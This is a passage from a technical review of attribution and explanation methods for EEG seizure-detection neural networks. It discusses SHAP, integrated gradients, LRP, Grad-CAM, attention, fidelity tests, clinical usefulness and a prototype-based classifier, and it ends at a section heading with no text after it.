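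Kawai and colleagues prove that the corrected shares keep the desired properties if the network processes each channel separately with the same filters. Detectors that combine channels early do not meet this condition. They also describe their Shapley method as needing no reference, which is true only in a narrow sense because the method still needs a rule for filling in the missing parts. Sarpong and Commey think this rule is often the most consequential choice in the method. The same correction is used for every recording, so it cannot adapt to the patient in the example.

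Another option is to average over many references, such as random stretches of real EEG. If the patient's right-sided rhythm were present in half of these stretches, the two explanations would average 2.75 for the left channel and 0.75 for the right. This is less arbitrary than using a flat line, but the scores depend on whose EEG the developer samples.

### Methods that work back through the layers

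The methods so far treat the detector as a formula. Others follow the score backwards through the network's layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the whole score at the output and hands it back, one layer at a time, in proportion to what each unit supplied:

Rᵢ = Σ over j of [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σ over k of xₖwₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance held by unit j, xᵢ is now the activity of unit i in the layer below, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. If a unit with 4 points of relevance received 0.6 from one input and 0.2 from another, it passes 3 points back to the first and 1 point to the second, so the total stays the same at every layer.

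Dividing by a number close to zero makes this rule unstable, so developers use variants that add a small constant or favour positive contributions, and the choice of variant affects the map. Under some rules, an input that the network ignores can still receive relevance. LRP cannot be applied to the two-channel example until someone builds the formula as a network, and different ways of building it could give different answers. A related method, DeepLIFT, passes back the difference between each unit's activity and its activity for a reference input, so it also requires choosing a reference.

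Grad-CAM stops at the network's last convolutional layer, where each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern appears in each place:

map = ReLU( Σ over k of αₖ × Aᵏ )

Aᵏ is the map of filter k, and αₖ is the average slope of the score with respect to that map. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so evidence against a seizure disappears. The result is coarse because the last layer has far fewer positions than the recording. That layer may also have no positions for electrodes, since many networks merge all the channels in their first layer. The result then shows when the evidence occurred, but not where on the head. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) applied six methods to large pretrained EEG models and attributed Grad-CAM's poor results to a similar mismatch between the method and the models' design.

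### Why attention weights are a separate case

Many recent EEG networks, including SeizureTransformer, contain attention layers. For each position in the signal, an attention layer calculates weights that set how much information to take from every other position. These weights do not divide the score among parts of the recording, although they are easy to plot and look like an explanation. A large weight shows that information moved from one position to another, but not whether it raised or lowered the score. Earlier layers may also have already mixed the signal from several moments.

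*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) tested attention weights in models that process text. Very different weights often produced nearly the same output, and in one example, randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. If two sets of weights fit the same prediction equally well, neither can be the reason for it. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objects that this test is too easy to fail. On some datasets, fixed weights worked as well as learned ones, so the experiment could not show much about attention there. It proposes training a second model whose weights must differ from the first, then checking whether the predictions stay the same.

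The two papers together suggest that attention may explain a model's output, but developers have to test this for each model and task. Neither paper used EEG. For a seizure detector, it is safer to apply one of the methods above to the whole network, including the attention layers.

### Difficulties peculiar to EEG

#### Neighbouring channels share electrodes

A disturbance at one electrode appears in several channels. In a bipolar montage, the channels F7–T7 and T7–P7 both include electrode T7. If the voltage at T7 rises by 10 microvolts, the first channel shifts by −10 and the second by +10. An attribution map may then highlight both channels, although there was only one event. In a common average montage of 19 electrodes, a rise of 190 microvolts at T7 raises the average by 10, so the T7 channel shifts by +180 and each of the other 18 channels by −10.

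Occlusion also fails when channels carry overlapping information. If a detector's score is the larger of the values in two neighbouring channels, and both values are 1, removing either channel leaves the score unchanged. Occlusion therefore assigns zero to both channels, while Shapley values assign a half to each. A developer who trusted the occlusion map would wrongly conclude that the region had played no part in the alarm.

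Shapley values also have a problem with channels that rise and fall together. Suppose that A and B in the first example were neighbours and always had the same value, usually 0. One version of the method fills in a missing channel with the value it usually has alongside the known channels. When A and B are both 1, either channel alone is then enough for the full score of 4, so each gets a share of 2, even though the detector's formula gives A twice the weight of B. Sarpong and Commey cite researchers who recommend this version and others who reject it.

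#### Evidence often lies in a rhythm

A rhythm spans many voltage samples, so scoring each sample can fail to show which rhythm a network used. *Time series saliency maps* demonstrates this with a small network built by hand to tell waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz. One of its filters passes slow waves and the other passes fast ones, so the researchers knew exactly how it worked. Integrated gradients over time highlighted regularly spaced moments in both kinds of wave, which does little to explain the decision. The same method applied over frequencies credited the 1 Hz component in the slow waves and the 4 Hz component in the fast ones.

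The change requires no new network. A transform T, such as the Fourier transform, rewrites the signal x as a set of components z that someone can turn back into x. The method then calculates integrated gradients for the components:

share of zᵢ = (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(T⁻¹(z))/∂zᵢ dt, along the line from z′ to z

This formula is for real numbers. Fourier components are complex numbers, so they need a slightly longer one. The shares still add up to the difference in score between the recording and the reference, but they are now assigned to rhythms, which suits the clinicians who asked for familiar features such as frequency bands.

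A pure frequency map does not show when each frequency occurs. A seizure rhythm that slows from 9 to 5 Hz over ten seconds would appear as a smear between those values, and the reader could not see it slow down. Transforms that keep both time and frequency reduce this problem, but with lower precision in each.

#### Masking produces signals the network never met

Occlusion, SHAP and LIME all depend on the detector's scores for altered recordings. Setting a channel to zero produces a flat line beside 18 normal traces. Blanking two seconds can leave a sudden step at each end, which looks rather like a sharp wave. The network was not trained on such signals, so its scores for them may be erratic, and those errors carry over into the explanation. Integrated gradients is also vulnerable because it computes gradients on faint copies of the recording, at points between a flat reference and the original.

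Ma and Wang change less of the recording. To measure the role of one frequency band in one channel, they filter out only that band from that channel and use the result as the reference for integrated gradients. To make the comparison specific to the patient, a developer could also fill the gap with that patient's EEG from an earlier quiet period.

### Early maps drawn for clinicians

Covert, Krishnan and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Automatic Seizure Detection*, give one of the clearer early examples of maps meant for a neurologist. They trained a network on recordings from 995 Cleveland Clinic patients to decide whether a seizure began within a 96-second window. The training labels did not include when in the window a seizure began or where it originated. On 38 other patients, the network found about 47% of the windows with a seizure onset at 99% specificity.

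The first display was an overlay that drew the EEG trace more strongly where the gradient of the raw score was larger. The gradient was calculated for every voltage sample and averaged over five trained models, and its sign was then discarded. Averaging helped because a single model tended to highlight only some of the relevant parts.

In the published example, a clinician noted that the patient was asleep until 40 to 45 seconds into the window. Waking then brought fast activity and muscle artifact, followed by sharp waves over the left front of the head, at Fp1, F7 and F3. The overlay emphasised the left side from 40 seconds onwards, which Covert and colleagues took as corroboration. This is weak evidence of fidelity, because the muscle artifact began at the same moment and a network that relied on muscle could have produced a similar picture. The overlay also left out the sign of the scores,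 so the reader can't tell evidence for a seizure from evidence against it. The display used a bipolar montage, so each trace combined the scores of two electrodes.

Their second display, sequence dropout, works like occlusion but omits an electrode instead of flattening it. This was possible because the network could accept any number of electrodes, since it applied the same filters to each one and averaged the results at the end. For a seizure that a clinician located at F8, F4 and T8, the score fell most when the researchers omitted F8, T8 or FT10. When they omitted whole regions, the right temporal region mattered most. Omitting a region partly solves the problem of overlapping neighbours, which affected this network because it took the maximum over adjacent electrodes.

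Leaving out an electrode avoids the flat line, but the network had trained on 21 electrodes, so a recording with 20 was still unfamiliar. Covert and colleagues also point out that when they omit the electrodes most involved in a seizure, muscle activity in the others may still reveal it, in which case the score barely falls. They showed one seizure for each method and asked a clinician to describe each. These examples illustrate the displays but don't establish how often the displays would be right.

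### From five-second windows to whole seizures

A map explains one score, but an alarm may depend on many scores. Gabeff, Teijeiro and colleagues (2021) studied both single scores and alarms in *Interpreting deep learning models for epileptic seizure detection on EEG signals*. They used 1,212 seizures from 568 patients and, with a future wearable device in mind, only four channels (F7–T7, T7–P7, F8–T8 and T8–P8). Three versions of their network, which differed in the length of their first filters, scored overlapping five-second windows.

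The researchers compared two ways of turning these scores into a detection. One multiplied the evidence from five to seven successive windows. The other subtracted an earlier score from the current one and raised a detection if the difference was large enough. The best combination used the second rule, comparing each score with the one 52.5 seconds before and requiring a rise of 0.45, and found 90% of the test seizures. Every recording contained a seizure and only a few minutes of EEG before it, so the researchers could not estimate false alarms per hour.

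Under the subtraction rule, which compares the current score with the score a minute earlier, a full explanation would need heat maps of both windows and a sentence about the rule. Suppose the score rises from 0.40 to 0.90 and triggers a detection. A heat map of the current five seconds explains the 0.90, but the detection also required the earlier score to be low. In a patient whose score is always around 0.90, the same five seconds would trigger nothing. One advantage of the rule over a fixed threshold is that it compares patients with themselves.

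Gabeff and colleagues adjusted random noise until it excited a chosen filter in a network's first layer as strongly as possible. The result was often a clean wave, whose frequency showed what the filter responded to. They then fed the wave to the whole network. In the version with the longest filters, a faint wave of 8 Hz, close to the normal resting rhythm, scored 0.05. When they allowed the noise to start at amplitudes ten times as large, the 8 Hz wave scored 0.95. They concluded that high amplitude was the main feature the networks had learned.

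Gabeff and colleagues next calculated SHAP values with a method based on DeepLIFT and drew them as coloured bands over the EEG. The bands mostly fell on large spikes at fairly regular intervals, which agrees with the first test, but some small waves were highlighted and some large ones were not. The bands also tended to line up across channels. The researchers were unsure whether the network had learned to look for synchrony or had found the same feature several times. Shared electrodes could also explain the alignment, because a spike at T7 must appear in both left-sided channels.

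The finding about amplitude is probably more useful to clinicians than any of the coloured bands, because it describes the detector's general behaviour and suggests a specific way it could fail, since chewing and loose electrodes also produce large signals. The researchers suspect that the networks would have learned more complex patterns from a larger group of patients.

### Explanations in frequencies and brain regions

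Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, start from an ordinary map of channels and moments and convert it into terms that neurologists use. Their method applies to any signal that is a weighted sum of components, x = Wz, and it doesn't require changes to the network:

share of component i = zᵢ × Σ over j of Wⱼᵢ × (Aⱼ / xⱼ)

Aⱼ is the credit that an existing method gave to sample j, so Aⱼ / xⱼ is the credit per unit of voltage. Wⱼᵢ is the amount that component i adds to sample j. For frequencies, the components are the waves of a Fourier transform. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) had already worked out this step for LRP, and Shama and colleagues show that the same formula holds for gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero reference.

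For locations, the components are about 5,500 points in the brain, and W describes how activity at each point spreads to the scalp. Converting scalp voltages into activity at these points is far less certain, because many patterns of activity can produce the same voltages at 19 electrodes and software has to choose one by making further assumptions. Any error in that estimate carries over proportionally to the explanation. The method also used a standard template head rather than each patient's anatomy.

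Shama and colleagues first tested attribution maps on simulated EEG. Each recording had one active point at a known location in the brain, and the rhythm of that point determined the correct class. Across five networks and four attribution methods, the maps identified the right frequency band in 94% to 100% of cases. They placed the source in the correct brain region, out of five, in 60% to 69% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The average error in locating the source was about 3 centimetres.

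They then trained the networks to detect seizures in two-second windows from 124 patients at Temple University Hospital whose seizures began in one region. Slow activity in the delta and theta bands (below about 8 Hz) received the most credit. This fits the patients' clinical notes, 43% of which mentioned theta abnormalities and 35% delta. The agreement is limited evidence, though, because the formula multiplies by the size of each component, and slow waves are usually the largest part of an EEG. They had also filtered out everything above 30 Hz, which removed much of the muscle activity that a detector might otherwise have used.

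The location map agreed with the onset region in the clinical notes about half the time, again with five regions to choose from. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time, but always choosing the right posterior region, where seizures began in 45 of the 124 patients, would be correct for 36%. The gain over a simple guess is therefore modest, though still notable because the networks were never given the onset regions. Agreement with the onset region is also an imperfect test of an explanation. A detector might respond mainly to the rhythm after it has spread, and an accurate map would then highlight a different region.

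Shama and colleagues drew these seizure maps only for windows that the networks had classified correctly. A nurse or technician needs the explanation most when an alarm may be false, but the study does not show what the maps look like for false alarms.

Ma and Wang pass the most influential channels, moments and frequency bands to a language model, which writes a report relating them to known physiology. They demonstrated this mainly on recordings from people with depression. Such a report would be easier to read than a heat map, but it could make a map with low fidelity more convincing, because the language model is asked to find a physiological meaning in whatever scores it receives.

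## Computer tests of attribution maps

Different methods can give different maps of the same alarm, and a neurologist can judge only which looks most plausible. Developers can test fidelity, or how well a map reflects what the detector relied on, without a human reader. In a planting test, they add a known signal to artificial data and check whether the map highlights it. In a scrambling test, they scramble what the network has learned and check whether the map changes. In a removal test, they delete the parts of a recording that the map rates highest and check whether the detector's score falls.

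Papers on EEG software often leave these tests out. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, searched the literature in late 2021 and found 33 studies that explained a deep-learning model. Most showed maps for one example or for one person's average. Two 2026 papers do much the same. *Multimodal Pretraining for Generalizable EEG Representation Learning* (2026) presents a Grad-CAM map of one correctly detected seizure window to support the claim that its network relies on meaningful features. *DRU-Mixer* (2026) infers that its network has identified the clinical information because its occlusion maps match the shape of interictal discharges, but such a match is evidence only of the maps' plausibility.

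### What the tests can and cannot show

In a planting test, researchers generate EEG with a known signal at a known place and time, train a network to recognise the signal, and measure how much of the map's attribution falls on it. They know where the signal is, but not which parts of the EEG the network used. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of tests for explanation methods, warns that a trained network may not rely on the planted feature as intended, so the correct attribution is certain only for networks that researchers build by hand. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, add that a network may need only a fraction of the planted signal. A map that correctly highlighted only that fraction would score badly.

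In a scrambling test, researchers replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, or retrain the network on shuffled labels. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that shuffled labels force the network to fit noise. The researchers then make new maps of the same recordings. If a map barely changes, it can't depend much on what the original network had learned, and it may just trace the recording's largest waves. If it does change, the method has met only a minimum standard, because a method that assigned random scores would also pass.

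A removal test uses the real network and real recordings. The developer deletes the highest-rated part, then the next, and records the score each time. Ma and Wang summarise the result as

average fall = (1/K) × Σ over k from 1 to K of [ F(0) − F(k) ]

F(0) is the score for the intact recording, and F(k) is the score after removing the k parts the map ranks highest. Suppose the score goes from 4 to 2, 1 and 1 as the developer removes three parts. The falls from the intact score are 2, 3 and 3, an average of 2.67. If removing the same parts in random order gives scores of 3.5, 3 and 1, the average fall is 1.5, so the map's average fall is 1.17 points larger than chance.

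The result depends on what replaces the removed parts of the input. In early experiments by Šimić and colleagues, with an unsuitable replacement, a network's probability fell from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whichever parts they altered. They therefore recommend repeating the test starting with the parts the map rates lowest. If the probability falls just as quickly in that order, either the map is uninformative or the replacement disturbed the network.

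A map can also pass a removal test and still mislead its reader. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, attribute this to suppressors, inputs that carry no information about the target but help the network to cancel noise in another input. Suppose that channel 1 records a seizure rhythm plus muscle activity, and channel 2 records only the muscle activity. A sensible detector would subtract one from the other:

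score = channel 1 − channel 2

When the rhythm is 4 and the muscle activity is −3, channel 1 reads 1, channel 2 reads −3, and the score is 4. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give one point to channel 1 and three points to channel 2. Removing channel 2 lowers the score from 4 to 1, which agrees with the map. The map therefore has high fidelity, but a neurologist would take it to mean that the seizure is mainly in channel 2, which contains no seizure activity.

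### Twelve methods on simulated EEG

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal combined planting and scrambling. They simulated one-second stretches of 62-channel EEG by placing signals inside a model head and adding noise. One network had to distinguish brief waves that differed in timing, direction or origin. Another had to distinguish bursts of rhythm in four frequency bands, and a third had to identify which half of the brain a signal came from. They repeated each task at five noise levels and compared twelve attribution methods.

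Eight of the twelve methods gave similar maps after scrambling in at least one task: saliency (the plain gradient), deconvolution, guided backpropagation, FullGrad and four relatives of Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM++, ScoreCAM, LayerCAM and Guided Grad-CAM). Guided Grad-CAM did so only in the frequency task, when the researchers randomised the weights. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are variants of the gradient that discard negative values on the way back through the network. The 33 earlier studies had used saliency more than any other method.

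Some of the eight methods had located the planted signal well. Saliency did so in all three tasks, so a developer who ran only the planting test would have approved it. But its maps looked much the same when the network had random weights. Saliency may have found the signal because the signal stood out in the recording.

DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and gradient times input all found the signals, and their maps changed after scrambling. DeepLIFT did best overall. The results for LRP and gradient times input are not independent, because the study's version of LRP is nearly the same calculation as gradient times input in this type of network.

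Grad-CAM's maps also changed after scrambling, but they were coarse and located signals poorly in time. Grad-CAM was the best method for locating signals on the scalp, though its accuracy fell quickly in the noisiest data. Its spatial accuracy may not carry over to many seizure detectors, because the test network kept its channels separate until its last convolutional layer.

In the frequency task, the researchers measured whether a map's credit fell on the burst, not whether the map identified the burst's frequency. The task therefore offers little to clinicians who want to know what type of signal raised the score. At the highest noise level, the network was right only 42% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so a map that missed the burst might have accurately reflected a network that had missed it too.

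The simulated data also contained no seizures and few of the artifacts that disturb real EEG.

### Seven methods on brain-computer-interface data

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran removal tests on real EEG in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*. The data came from research on brain-computer interfaces, which use brain signals to control a computer or monitor a person's state. Participants had imagined moving parts of the body, seen a computer make an error, or grown drowsy in a driving simulator. The researchers trained two networks on each dataset and tested seven attribution methods on 3,000 short recordings, with randomly generated maps for comparison.

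In one test, researchers set a short stretch of one channel to zero, repeated this 100 times at random positions, and correlated each stretch's attribution with the resulting change in the score. In another, they deleted the highest-rated samples, 1% of the recording at a time.

Gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP did better than random maps. Their median correlations ranged from 0.4 to 1, and deleting less than a tenth of the data lowered the network's probability for its chosen answer to below 0.2. Saliency, deconvolution and guided backpropagation mostly did no better than random maps, with median correlations around 0.

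Cui and colleagues explain the difference with a network that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Removing an input lowers the score by its weight times its value, but the gradient is the weight alone. If the score is 2A + B, with A at 0.1 and B at 1, the gradient is twice as large for A as for B, but removing A lowers the score by 0.2 and removing B lowers it by 1.

The gradient alone is a poor way to explain an alarm, because it measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the input, while the reader wants to know what produced the score. *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* relied on gradient maps to conclude that its network had learned the correct features.

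The test also favours the four better methods to some extent. Cui and colleagues removed data by setting it to zero, which is also the reference value that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT used. A developer who replaced the removed data with the patient's ordinary EEG might get a different ranking.

#### Good on average, unreliable for one recording

Even the four better methods gave inconsistent results for single recordings. On the imagined-movement data, when the longest stretches were deleted, correlations ranged from 0.6 to 1 for one network and from 0.2 to 0.8 for the other. On the drowsiness data, they ranged from 0.8 to 1.

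Cui and colleagues illustrate the danger with two maps that looked alike, one from each network. In the first, deleting the highlighted 7% of the data lowered the network's probability from 0.5 to 0. In the second, removing the electrode given the most credit, CP3, raised the probability from 0.60 to 0.98, a problem that a reader could not have detected from the map's appearance.

They propose attaching a small test report to every map, which would suit seizure detectors. For a 19-channel recording, removing each channel in turn takes only 19 extra runs of the network. If removing the map's top-ranked channels hardly lowers the network's score, the software could withhold the map. They also recommend smoothing each map and hiding its low scores to make it readable. They run the deletion test on this processed version, so the result applies to the map the reader sees.

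### SHAP and LIME on seizure recordings

Sánchez-Hernández, Torres-Ramos and colleagues (2024) used recordings of actual seizures in *Evaluation of the Relation between Ictal EEG Features and XAI Explanations*. They trained a published convolutional network separately for each patient to classify two-second windows as ictal or non-ictal. With the best settings, average accuracy was 0.84 on the Boston children's collection, 0.73 on the Siena collection and 0.64 on a subset of the Temple University Hospital collection. Guessing would give 0.5 because the test data contained equal numbers of both kinds of window.

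They then used SHAP and LIME to give each channel a single score in the ictal windows. For comparison, they calculated 14 standard features of each channel, such as its range, its peak frequency and how often it crosses zero, for the whole signal and for three frequency bands (56 features in all). If the network relied on channels where the seizure was strongest by one of these measures, the channel scores should rise or fall with that feature.

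The large majority of correlations between the SHAP scores and the signal features were negligible (below 0.3 in either direction), and most of the rest were low (0.3 to 0.5). The researchers list five patients with a moderate or high correlation for at least one feature. In one of them, the network's accuracy was 0.96, and the SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the variability of the beta band (12–25 Hz). In another, the correlation reached 0.66 although accuracy was only 0.63. Even these cases do not clearly show that the network relied on the brain's seizure activity, because muscle also produces activity in the beta band.

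The maps are less plausible because their highest scores usually do not fall on the channels with the largest or fastest activity, where an expert might expect them.

The low correlations between the attribution scores and the 56 features don't establish whether the SHAP and LIME maps are faithful to the network. The network may have used something the features do not capture, such as the shape of a wave or its timing across channels, in which case even an accurate map would show low correlations. The correlation measure also misses relationships that rise and then fall. It is equally possible that SHAP and LIME misrepresented the network. Scrambling the network or removing the highest-scoring channels would have helped to separate these possibilities, but the study compared the scores only with the features.

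The features are also an imperfect substitute for expert judgement, because neurologists identify many seizures by how a rhythm evolves over ten seconds or more, which a two-second window can't show.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The simulated-EEG and interface studies both favoured DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient times input, and the interface study also favoured integrated gradients. Newer work makes it harder to recommend any single method for all detectors.

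Šimić and colleagues compared eleven methods and a random baseline on five datasets, including engine sensors and fetal heart recordings, with five kinds of network and 23 ways of filling the gaps. Occlusion did best overall, and Grad-CAM did almost as well on convolutional networks. Integrated gradients came next. KernelSHAP and LIME did so badly that the researchers advise against using them on raw time series. DeepLIFT usually did reasonably well, but its average rank was 8.1 out of ten on a transformer, a network built from attention layers. SeizureTransformer also contains attention layers, so DeepLIFT may not suit that detector despite its success on simulated EEG.

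The researchers also checked their measure on an untrained network, for which no map should separate important from unimportant parts. For one dataset and design, the trained network's best score was 0.45, while the untrained network never exceeded 0.006. In a smaller demonstration on a network that detects epilepsy, gradient times input scored highest, followed by DeepLIFT, and saliency and KernelSHAP scored far lower.

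Ma and Wang tested six methods on five large networks pretrained on many hours of EEG. The tasks were recognising depression, abnormal recordings and events such as periodic discharges, which are sharp waves that repeat at fairly regular intervals. None of the tasks was seizure detection itself. To test the channel scores, they removed one channel at a time, ranked the channels by the size of the resulting fall, and compared that ranking with the map's. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

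No method was best across all networks and tasks. On normal recordings, occlusion scored 0.99 for the network EEGMamba but −0.41 for another, BIOT. On abnormal recordings, integrated gradients scored 0.98 for a third network, CBraMod, but only 0.09 for BIOT. Ma and Wang suggest that BIOT may have scored poorly because it performed worse on the task, since a map can't show a meaningful pattern that the network never learned. They name only one normal and one abnormal patient for these figures, so other patients might give a different ranking.

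Occlusion's high scores are also weaker evidence than those of other methods, because occlusion is nearly the same procedure as the test. It can still fail if the two replace the removed signal differently.

Fidelity over time was generally low. Ma and Wang divided recordings with periodic discharges into 5, 9 or 15 segments, depending on the network, and removed one segment at a time. They marked only five of 29 correlations as significantly above zero, partly because there were so few segments. With five, even a correlation of 0.8 can easily arise by chance. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* reports a similar difficulty with its depression network, whose maps over time were too unstable to interpret, so the analysis concentrated on channels and frequency bands.

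That study also measured how closely the methods agreed on the order of the channels. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM agreed closely (0.93, where 1 means the same order), while DeepSHAP, a Shapley-based method, agreed much less with the others (0.36 to 0.44). Agreement can't replace a fidelity test, because related methods can share a mistake. Grad-CAM can't separate electrodes in this network, and the researchers supplemented it with gradient times input, a close relative of integrated gradients, which may explain much of the agreement.

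The table compares the methods across four studies. Its last column gives the highest and lowest correlations for channel scores across Ma and Wang's networks and tasks.

| Method | Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal: simulated EEG | Cui and colleagues: brain-computer interfaces | Šimić and colleagues: other time series | Ma and Wang: large EEG networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Accurate, changed after scrambling | Better than random | Middling, poor on a transformer | Not tested |
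| Gradient times input | Accurate, changed after scrambling | Better than random | Middling | Not tested |
| LRP | Accurate, changed after scrambling | Better than random | Not tested | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients | Not tested | Better than random | Good | 0.98 to −0.35 |
| Saliency | Changed little after scrambling | Mostly no better than random | Middling | Not tested |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | Changed little after scrambling | Mostly no better than random | Middling | Not tested |
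| Grad-CAM | Good for place, poor for time | Not tested | Among the best on convolutional networks | 0.70 to −0.34 |
| Occlusion | Not tested | Not tested | Best overall | 0.99 to −0.41 |
| SHAP and LIME | Not tested | Not tested | Worst apart from random maps | 0.98 to −0.24 |

The results for SHAP and LIME probably conflict because the tests divided the input into different numbers of parts. Estimating each part's contribution is much easier for about 20 channels than for hundreds of separate samples. Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues scored whole channels, so the poor results on raw time series are not direct evidence against their maps.

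Fidelity can also vary with the detector's confidence. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) tested maps of a network that flags at-risk heartbeats in people with epilepsy. With guided backpropagation, the median fidelity score was 0.70 for correctly flagged beats and −0.09 for missed ones. Across methods, fidelity correlated strongly with the network's predicted probability. If EEG detectors behave the same way, maps will be least reliable for borderline alarms, where a reader most needs help. Ma and Wang averaged their maps over correct classifications with a probability of at least 0.7, so their figures may be too favourable for ordinary use.

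### Which clinical needs a map could meet

Of the needs clinicians voiced, showing which channels raised the score has the best support. Developers would have to test attribution methods on the detector itself before choosing one, because a method that works on one network can fail on another. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting at least one scrambling test, one measure of fidelity and one of stability, meaning how little the map changes when the recording changes slightly. For a single alarm, the software would also need a removal check like the one Cui and colleagues propose. Even then, a highlighted channel affected the score but does not necessarily contain the seizure.

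The evidence is weaker for maps that highlight the moments that influenced the detector's decision. Several methods found brief signals in simulated EEG, but the results on large networks were mostly poor. A plot of the detector's score over time avoids this problem because it shows the detector's output directly. The experts in the seizure-prediction interviews found this plot the most intuitive display.

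Shama and colleagues still have the most encouraging result for identifying the type of signal. Their maps identified the right frequency band in at least 94% of simulated recordings. Clinicians could use this information in a familiar form, such as "mostly 4–8 Hz", but a developer would first have to repeat the test on real seizures by filtering out the identified band and checking that the detector's score falls.

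Maps can help developers look for artifacts. Cui and colleagues found maps that highlighted a loose electrode, and others that highlighted muscle activity as evidence that a driver was alert. *Time series saliency maps* applied integrated gradients to the separated components of one seizure recording and found that the components containing interference received no credit. This is reassuring for that recording but is little evidence about others. On a ward, credit on a muscle component would be ambiguous, because the detector might be relying on the muscle activity or subtracting it.

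Clinicians asked for the share of past alarms that were real, the population the detector was trained on, the usual causes of false alarms and the name of the person responsible for the decision. No attribution map can provide any of these.

The largest gap concerns false alarms. Like Shama and colleagues, Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues explained only windows that the network had classified correctly. A developer could run the same removal tests on false alarms, and report those results separately, to find out whether the maps stay accurate when the detector is wrong.

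## Experiments on whether explanations help people read EEG

An attribution map can pass a fidelity test without changing its reader's decisions. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers have to score how well people read EEG with and without it. Two experiments did something close to this, with eight readers each. One used intensive-care EEG and a prototype model, and the other used sleep recordings and attribution maps.

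### How a prototype model decides

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes ProtoPMed-EEG, a prototype model, meaning one that classifies a new recording by comparing it with stored real ones. It sorts 50-second stretches of intensive-care EEG into six classes. These are seizure, lateralised and generalised periodic discharges (LPD and GPD), lateralised and generalised rhythmic delta activity (LRDA and GRDA), and "other", which includes normal EEG. Periodic discharges are repeating sharp waves, and rhythmic delta activity consists of regular slow waves. Lateralised patterns appear on one side of the head and generalised patterns on both. The researchers wanted to test the hypothesis that the periodic and rhythmic patterns lie on a spectrum with seizures. These patterns may also harm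 the brain if they persist.

The model works in four steps:

1. A network turns the recording into 1,275 numbers, 255 for each ten seconds.
2. The program compares these numbers with those of 45 stored samples, the prototypes. Each class has five prototypes, and each of the 15 possible pairs of classes has one that lies between them.
3. For each class, the program multiplies every similarity by a weight and adds up the results.
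4. It converts the six totals into probabilities.

The calculation is

similarity = 64 × cosine of the angle between the two sets of numbers

score of class c = Σ over prototypes j of similarityⱼ × weight of prototype j for class c

probability of class c = exp(score of c) / Σ exp(scores of all six classes)

Each prototype's weight starts at +1 for its own class or classes and −1 for the others, and training then adjusts it. Suppose there were only three prototypes and the weights kept their starting values. A new recording has a similarity of 20 to a seizure prototype, 19.5 to an LPD prototype and 30 to one between the two. The seizure score is 20 − 19.5 + 30 = 30.5, and the LPD score is −20 + 19.5 + 30 = 29.5. The other four classes each score −69.5. The model would give a 73% probability of seizure and 27% of LPD, and could show the in-between prototype as the main reason.

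Barnett and colleagues observe that LPDs matching a prototype between seizure and LPD tend to repeat faster or otherwise look more like seizures, so a doctor might treat them more aggressively.

Each prototype is a real recording, because during training the program repeatedly replaces it with the most similar sample from a pool of 10,641, each labelled by at least 20 experts. Barnett and colleagues describe the explanation as having perfect fidelity because the comparison it presents is the one the program uses to calculate its answer.

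This is true of steps 2 to 4, but step 1 is an ordinary opaque network. The researchers acknowledge that a clinician must guess which qualities of the signal made two recordings count as similar. If a temporal rhythm overlaid with jaw-muscle bursts matches a stored seizure that also has muscle bursts, the reader can't tell whether the rhythm or the bursts produced the match. The full display also shows only three prototypes at a time, while the score adds up all 45.

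### Accuracy against a black box

The researchers used 50,697 samples from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, with no patient in both the training and test sets. They compared their model with SPaRCNet, the opaque network whose layers they had reused and retrained for step 1.

For seizures, the area under the ROC curve was 0.87 for the prototype model and 0.86 for SPaRCNet. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen seizure sample scores higher than a randomly chosen sample of another kind. Averaged over the six classes, the areas were 0.91 and 0.89. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to false marks, was 0.25 for seizures (0.19 for SPaRCNet) and 0.74 overall (0.70 for SPaRCNet). Seizures were by far the prototype model's weakest class on this measure. On 1,500 samples from another hospital, the prototype model's average ROC area fell to 0.85.

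Barnett and colleagues report that their prototype model has a highly significant lead over the black box, SPaRCNet. In the preprint, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, they also resampled whole patients instead of single samples, which is the better test because samples from one patient resemble each other. The prototype model then beat SPaRCNet on the ROC measure for seizures in 70% of the resamples and on the precision–recall measure in 87%, while researchers usually want at least 95%. Some of the lead may also come from the prototype model's longer input, since it takes in 50 seconds of EEG at a time and SPaRCNet takes in ten.

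It is safer to conclude that the two are about equally accurate. That is still important, because it means the researchers made the last steps readable without losing accuracy.

### Eight readers, with and without help

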